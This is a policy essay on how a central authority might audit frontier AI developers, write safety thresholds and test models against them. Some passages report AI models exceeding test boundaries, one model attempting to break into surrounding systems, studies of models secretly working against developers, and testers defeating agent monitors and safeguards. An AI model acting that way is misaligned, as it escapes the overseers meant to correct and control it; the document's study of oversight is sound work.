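| AAL-2, moderate | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas sampled | Problems in other areas; long-running concealment; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more per audit |
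| AAL-3, high | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

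At AAL-1, the auditor queries several versions of one system, with and without its filters, over a few weeks or months, and largely accepts the company's account of everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor also reruns a sample of the company's tests, reads records of its decisions and interviews staff from several departments. To check that the company has deployed the version under audit, the auditor takes a statistical signature of the model's answers.

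The 30-day reviews described earlier would cost about $420,000 each, which is typical of AAL-1. An authority that relied on them could approve a model after finding no evidence of danger, but it would have to trust the company's account of any systems the company had not submitted. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so an accurate audit of OpenAI's public products could still have missed it. An AAL-2 audit takes months, which is too long for each new model but would suit the regular company inspections suggested earlier.

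AAL-3 requires auditors who can examine any model, decision or document over several years, along with automatic monitoring of the company's systems. The auditors also need compute accounting, a record of the company's chip use complete enough that undeclared work would show up as a gap. This is technically difficult, and the unaccounted time would have to be very small. If a company with 100,000 H100s could account for 95% of its chip time in a month, the chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their rated speed in the other 5%, enough for a model above the European threshold.

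AAL-3 also needs a way to give auditors full access to a model without letting them copy it. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried sealed computing environments for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. There may also be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI.

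For AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is using every opportunity to deceive them. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, interview staff at short notice and take some chips apart to look for tampering. The company's machines would also keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues would use AAL-4 for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Their date of late 2027 for AAL-4 depends on heavy investment starting soon, and it looks optimistic. If the logs required new chips with built-in meters, developing and distributing those chips could take more than five years.

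### Trade secrets and stolen models

Developers object that deeper access could expose their trade secrets. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Company staff might therefore watch evaluators as they work, and evaluators might be barred from working inside two companies at the same time. Barring them would noticeably reduce the number of audits, because so few people are qualified. Disputes are hard to avoid because the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones that show whether the model is dangerous.

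Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with this problem. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties for breaking them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. AI developers already trust their own employees with the same secrets, and those employees may be the greater risk, since rival companies regularly recruit them.

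An outside reviewer who has seen the confidential material can also tell the public whether the redacted passages matter. METR did this when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that its staff read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in a wider pilot, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

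Stolen parameters would do more damage than a leaked document, because the thief could run the model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors send their test programs to the developer's machines and receive only the results. Auditors could first write the programs on a mock version of the model. Running tests this way reduces the risk of theft but does not remove it, because someone could reconstruct parameters from some kinds of results. Charnock and colleagues point out that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. For the most sensitive work, auditors could use a secure room at the developer's site.

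Outside testing can also let a model escape. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners. Some cyber tests reduce a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, which adds to the risk.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn of a return to the "rubber stamping" they see in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Auditors in other fields often treat 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as the most that one client can safely provide. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would struggle to stay below this limit; if it had five clients paying equal amounts, for example, each would provide 20% of its income.

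Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies vary. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for its work as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with those companies.

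Insurers could pay instead, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could also pay, using a fund to which all developers contribute. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and don't yet recommend any of them.

Even with independent funding, evaluators would depend on the developer for access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, experienced this when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express reports that they had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited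 and redacted their report.

Central review has a clear advantage here. An authority with a legal right of access doesn't need an invitation, and its fees, if set by law, would not depend on its findings. It would still need people who can notice when transcripts are missing.

### Classified findings

Governments also keep information secret. The US executive order of June 2026 created the classified benchmark for cyber abilities, and the public can see neither the tests nor the threshold for further review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Experts outside the process can't catch mistakes.

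Some secrecy is justified, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain instructions for building one. Developers who knew the questions could also train their models to pass. The Federation's article therefore proposes that people with security clearance at federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, give a second opinion on the standards. Government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time, and the government has a model for at most 30 days.

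*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule for published research that would also suit an authority. Researchers would publish their evidence if it was safe to do so and otherwise show it to independent reviewers in confidence. If they could do neither, they could still describe their work but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. An authority following this rule could not base an approval or refusal on a test that only the people who wrote it had examined. A developer that failed a classified test would also need someone with clearance to challenge the result on its behalf.

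Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to check. Their example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, for which they consider the disclosure unusually good. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies tested the model. But the company removed key sections of the risk assessment and measured the model's abilities largely with its own methods.

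### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

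Anthropic's agreement with METR came closest to the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly criticise these redactions but not reveal the redacted content. The arrangement has many features of AAL-2 but falls well short of AAL-3 because it excludes the architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

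OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
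| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they break Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and can speak only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That last omission is serious for a reviewer, because it leaves out how the company makes decisions, which nobody can learn by testing a model.

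Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Whoever is right, an authority that relies on staff interviews would need legal protection for the people it interviews.

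Even limited access has produced useful results. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report did not appear until 20 October and 5 November.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for the regulator, and the bank can't choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and has no legal duty to keep it. A central authority could give its inspectors the same practical access, including computers, offices and everyday conversations with staff, along with a legal right to stay.

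## Writing safety criteria before the models exist

Inspectors with full access to a company would still need to know which findings should keep a model off the market. An authority can tell them through a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, or a general standard, such as a duty to drive at a safe speed. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the work each requires. A rule takes more work to write, because regulators have to decide in advance which conduct to allow. A standard takes more work to apply, because drivers, police officers and judges each have to decide what it means in a particular case. Rules therefore save work overall when similar cases come up often.

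Frontier models are few, which favours standards over precise tests. Suppose a precise test for one danger costs $5 million to develop and saves $200,000 of expert time per review, so that it recovers its cost after 25 reviews. An authority that reviews 24 new models a year would fall just short of that if the test went out of date within a year. If it also used the test on 300 updates a year, it would recover the cost in about a month.

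Standards are also easier to revise. A legislature that puts a number in a statute usually has to pass another law to change it, whereas officials can apply a phrase such as "adequate safeguards" using what they have learned since. But a developer about to spend $100 million on a training run can't tell from that phrase whether officials will let it sell the result. *From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for frontier AI, under close supervision, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. That order makes sense while nobody knows which tests work, but it gives regulators the most discretion when they have the fewest experts.

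### Three kinds of criterion

Companies have also written their own criteria. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, frontier developers promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they reduced it. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. The examples below come from that paper and from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

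| Kind of criterion | What it limits or requires | Real wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | Google DeepMind, on cyberattacks: enough help to attackers for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much expected harm is too much |
| Capability threshold | An ability that triggers stronger safeguards | OpenAI, on biology and chemistry: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | How much assistance is meaningful |
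| Required safeguards | What the developer must have in place | OpenAI, before release of a high-risk model: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much remaining risk is acceptable |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, but it falls short because it gives no figure for probability or severity. Aircraft regulators, by comparison, expect a system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

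A complete criterion needs all three parts. The risk threshold reflects what the public cares about, but nobody can test a model against it directly. Reviewers can test for an ability and inspect safeguards, but those checks are useful only if someone has shown that a model with that ability and those safeguards stays below that threshold.

Definitions of severe harm also differ widely. The California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the laws but not severe under OpenAI's definition, although the company states that its safeguards also address lesser harms. California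 counts property damage from a single incident, so 2,000 unconnected frauds costing $1 million each would not reach its threshold, even though they total $2 billion.

### From an accepted probability to a single model

Suppose a government accepts a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 that AI models cause a mass-casualty biological attack that would not have happened without them. Twenty frontier models are on the market, and the government gives each an equal share of the risk, or 1 in 200,000.

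Suppose also that ten groups a year attempt such an attack. Without AI, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and unrestricted use of a particular model would double that chance. The model would then add 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the yearly probability of an attack. That is twenty times its share, so its safeguards would have to keep 95% of the groups from getting useful help.

The answer depends heavily on how likely the attack is to succeed without AI:

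| Chance of success per attempt without AI | Risk the unrestricted model adds each year | Share of groups its safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% |

Nobody can measure that chance. Anterola and colleagues point out that the modern record contains practically no sophisticated biological attacks, so the number of attempts, the rate of success and the resulting deaths are hypothetical. Experts can estimate them, but no data exist to test their estimates. Nobody can measure the share of groups that the safeguards stop either, because the groups don't take part in tests.

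Dividing the risk among models creates another problem, because a group that one model refuses can try the other 19. If each model independently stopped 95% of groups, a group that tried all 20 would have a 64% chance of getting help from at least one.

The model's effect on an attack is just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If every stage had a 1 in 10 chance, the whole attack would have a one in a million chance. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance tenfold, but one that doubled the chance at every stage would raise it 64-fold. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where models already help a great deal. The later stages depend on materials and practical laboratory skill, though specialised design tools and laboratory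 robots are starting to make them easier too. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support a numerical threshold in biology.

They do work out an illustrative figure for cyberattacks, because there is far more data on ordinary crime. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their assumptions, selling access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the public would add $67.9 billion a year. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would mean limiting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public sale would give them (1 ÷ 67.9). The limit would be 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.74% if it costs $1 trillion.

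Anterola and colleagues say plainly that even this calculation rests mostly on guesses. They chose the figures for how far each type of restricted access reduces harm, and they did not count the harm that defenders using the same model would prevent. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Removing all of that harm would still leave $18.25 billion, which would allow 5.5% of public access. They also compare a yearly total with the $1 billion that California applies to a single incident. An auditor would need to know how often criminals pass identity checks, evade monitoring, take over legitimate accounts or steal the model. The calculation is useful as a list of things to measure, but an authority could not use it to defend a refusal in court.

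### OpenAI's Critical level and Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model reaching a level that its developer had defined beforehand. Under OpenAI's framework, whose current version dates from April 2025, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws and write working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

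OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It published its evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in some browsers. Astra did well and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

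Even with these impressive results, someone had to decide whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems. The framework allows for this by basing the decision on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. OpenAI concluded from the evidence as a whole that Astra had reached the level. Although staff still had to make the decision, they knew from the written threshold what to look for, and it would have made the opposite conclusion hard to defend.

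The framework was much less helpful on what to do next. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level, but did not describe those safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements but continued smaller-scale work. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later.

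OpenAI therefore wrote the standard for the safeguards in the same weeks as it applied it to a finished model it wanted to sell. This was probably not a clear breach of the framework, because the formal finding came only once the company considered the safeguards ready. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

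OpenAI supported its decision mainly by comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* doesn't compare these results with limits the company had set beforehand. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once. Other software might then stop the attacker, but nobody had written down what overall failure rate would be too high.

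### Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has had more trouble with its thresholds than OpenAI has. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes two thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help better-resourced groups, such as teams with expert support, cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.

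In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached CB-1 because tests could not rule it out. Anterola and colleagues quote the documentation for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic admits that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. Anthropic also concedes there that "many models already" provide significant help if the CB-2 wording is taken "at face value". It nevertheless decided that Opus 4.7 had not reached CB-2. It explained that the literal reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

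Here Anthropic put its own judgement ahead of the text of its policy. It may well have been right, since a model can be useful to an expert without making a pandemic more likely. But an outsider who had read only the policy would have predicted the opposite decision. A central authority that approved a model on such grounds would find it hard to refuse a rival's model that fit the same description.

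The problem remained even with a numerical threshold. Anthropic had set a twofold improvement in experts' written laboratory plans as a warning sign. Opus 4 produced a 1.82-fold improvement and Opus 4.5 a 1.97-fold one. The company judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.5's true effect was below the threshold.

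Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to work out a threshold for cyberattacks, but the new version dropped the category. For biological and chemical weapons, a version from April no longer lists the test results that would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has moved from rules towards standards, the reverse of what Schuett and colleagues recommended.

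The missing cyber threshold made a difference in April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model. Testers tried both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as High, the level below Critical, and introduced safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. Anterola and colleagues think this performance would also have made it High under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy had no cyber threshold that required them.

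### What comparisons of the frameworks found

Anterola and colleagues wanted to find minimum thresholds that all three companies could share. They collected the companies' exact wording, translated it into a common measure where they could, and asked what evidence an auditor would need. For cyberattacks, they propose stronger safeguards for any model that completes the 32-step attack at least once when limited to 100 million tokens per attempt. No model had done so before 2026. An auditor could check this without estimating damage in dollars. The rule also requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is redundant because a single success always meets that requirement.

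The proposed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a model making progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for three months. This fits the three companies' existing language, because OpenAI's framework refers to a fivefold speed-up sustained "for several months". But by the time anyone could confirm the speed-up, the field would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the earlier rate, or 30 months' worth if "several" meant six. OpenAI's framework also includes an earlier warning sign, a research agent that outperforms human scientists, which would need its own test.

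*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, with quotations to support the scores. Anthropic's framework, before its February rewrite, scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on plans to identify dangers nobody had thought of.

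Stelling and colleagues, who gave these low scores, work at SaferAI, a non-profit whose researchers had also proposed the scoring scheme. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. Their most useful finding for a regulator is probably that a company that adopted the best practice from each of its rivals would score 54%, which means that much of what a typical framework lacks is already in another company's.

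They also found that companies use noncommittal language at the most important points, such as "may consider" in provisions about pausing development. Several companies judge their own risks relative to what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Even with these conditions, one careless developer could lower the standard for the others.

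California's law may encourage developers to word their safety frameworks vaguely. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but not for setting a weak threshold. A company that promises to pause when a model completes a named test is easier to fine than one that promises to respond appropriately.

### The European record

European law also relies heavily on companies' own criteria. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code specifies what the framework must cover but largely leaves each company to define which risks are acceptable and to justify its choice.

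In May, OpenAI (2026) published such a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the European code and California's law. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so the thresholds it wrote voluntarily have become the main content of its legal compliance. The new document applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. An authority that wrote its own criteria could close that gap, but it would have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

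Detailed public criteria have been slow to write even for familiar products. The AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run medical devices. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these duties into technical specifications, but they did not finish in time. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law in force since 27 July moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, delays of 16 and 12 months. A single authority might work faster, since standards bodies seek consensus among many companies and countries. But the standards bodies were writing specifications for existing uses of AI, which should be easier than writing them for models that haven't been built yet.

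### Asking the developer to make the case

An authority could avoid predicting every danger by requiring the developer to argue that each new model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

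A safety case starts with a main claim, for instance that releasing a model to paying customers won't materially increase the risk of a successful attack on a power grid. The developer divides this into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Stelling and colleagues list three common kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

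Reviewers then look for the weakest part of the developer's argument. Suppose a developer argues that refusals, automatic filters and account monitoring each miss 10% of attackers. If the safeguards fail independently, one attacker in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the same disguise fools all of them, one in ten does. The 10% figures would be the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to ask for evidence that the failures are unrelated. A reviewer working from a list of required safeguards would probably not ask for this evidence.

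Companies already do something similar. Under its framework, OpenAI asks staff for a report that sets out, for each route to severe harm, the safeguards and the evidence that they work. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, required "an affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

OpenAI has since proposed a version of this for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), a post by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for shared capability thresholds, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance on how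 much monitoring must improve before each threshold. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does.

OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and improves fairly steadily as models grow. But it depends on the text used to measure it, and training by trial and reward can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations as well, and accepts that interpreting the results would take some judgement. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes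 a post in which Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

The main objection to safety cases is that someone still has to judge the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is unacceptable. The developer also chooses the claims and gathers most of the evidence, so a case may be persuasive more because it is well written than because the model is safe. Competent reviewers could disagree about the same case, and a small authority might struggle to find a competent reviewer at all.

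An authority could make these judgements more consistent by assigning a second team to look for flaws in each case and by publishing its reasons for every decision. When refusing a case, it could then name the claim that lacked evidence, which is easier to defend in court than general unease. After several similar decisions, developers could plan around these precedents, and officials could turn the recurring points into rules.

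### The case for partial criteria

An authority may not need a full definition of "safe enough" to start. Officials could now write rules for refusing approval, whatever a model's abilities, if the developer can't stop its agents quickly, hasn't checked its barriers to the internet, or has no way to report incidents.

Capability thresholds can also be useful even when they are incomplete. OpenAI's definition of Critical was vague, and the required safeguards were missing, but the definition still led the company to act 16 months after taking its current form. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful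 cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. A company would be unlikely to accept this overhead and disruption for a threshold it didn't take seriously.

The threshold only partly explains OpenAI's stronger safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for them, the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have done less if the attack had not recently embarrassed it. A central authority could make the response depend less on embarrassment by attaching a legal duty to the threshold. Developers could prepare for that duty only if the authority published the threshold, which the US government has not done with its classified cyber benchmark.

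Central review can start with partial criteria if the authority can also refuse a model for a serious reason that isn't on the list. Otherwise, a developer could meet every written condition and still release a model with a danger nobody had foreseen. The authority can add to the list as reviewers learn more. This works best for models that stay on the developer's machines, where a new condition can still take effect after release. The list has to be right before an open-weight model is released, because the developer can't apply later conditions to copies people have already downloaded.

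## Testing a model against the criteria

A written safety criterion helps only if reviewers can tell whether a model meets it. A few successful attempts are enough to show that a model can carry out an attack, but showing that its safeguards almost never fail takes far more testing. A short test will probably miss a rare failure.

### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure

Suppose a model fails independently in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a failure rate if it would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a failure, a reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure.

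One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the reviewer would need 4.7 million runs to reach the same conclusion. If the developer repairs the fault instead, then strictly speaking the count has to start again, because the repaired model is a different model.

The cost depends on what counts as a run. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes, according to the programmer Simon Willison. A short question of 500 tokens with a 1,000-token answer would cost 5.5 cents. If an agent read 2 million tokens and wrote 600,000 over eight hours, the run would cost $50.

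| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost with short questions | Cost with eight-hour agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $165 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $16,500 | $15 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $165,000 | $150 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $165 million | $150 billion |

An authority could afford to ask every new model 3 million short questions. The same number of agent tasks would cost fifteen times the yearly budget of the American testing unit. They would also take 24 million hours of running time, or 100 days with 10,000 copies of the model working at once. Somebody would then have to check the records. If an AI did this and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless runs, people would still have to review 60,000 false alarms.

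These figures assume that each run is a fresh draw from the situations the model will meet in use, but repeated runs of the same test are not fresh draws. Suppose testers design 300 agent tasks and run each one 10,000 times. If failures depend mostly on the situation, the testers have sampled only 300 situations, and 3 million runs without a failure show only that fewer than 1% of such situations cause one. The number of different tasks staff can design will probably limit an authority's claims more than the price of running them.

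A failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that language models in public use process billions of queries a day. At that rate, every billion queries would produce a thousand failures.

Showing that safeguards can fail takes much less effort. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk reports that they spent less than 12 hours testing each one, got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information usable in an attack. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the products. But a reviewer doesn't need statistical significance to reject the claim that nobody can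 get past a safeguard, so testing gives an authority much better grounds for refusing a model than for approving one.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies, which they thought was about the most anyone could usually afford, would take 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

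They also examined a way to reduce testing, in which programmers fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Similarly, when AI developers show that a new model fails less often than the last one, a reviewer can't tell from the improvement how often the new model still fails.

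Another popular idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on the output. The system would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli objected that no experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards faces the same objection.

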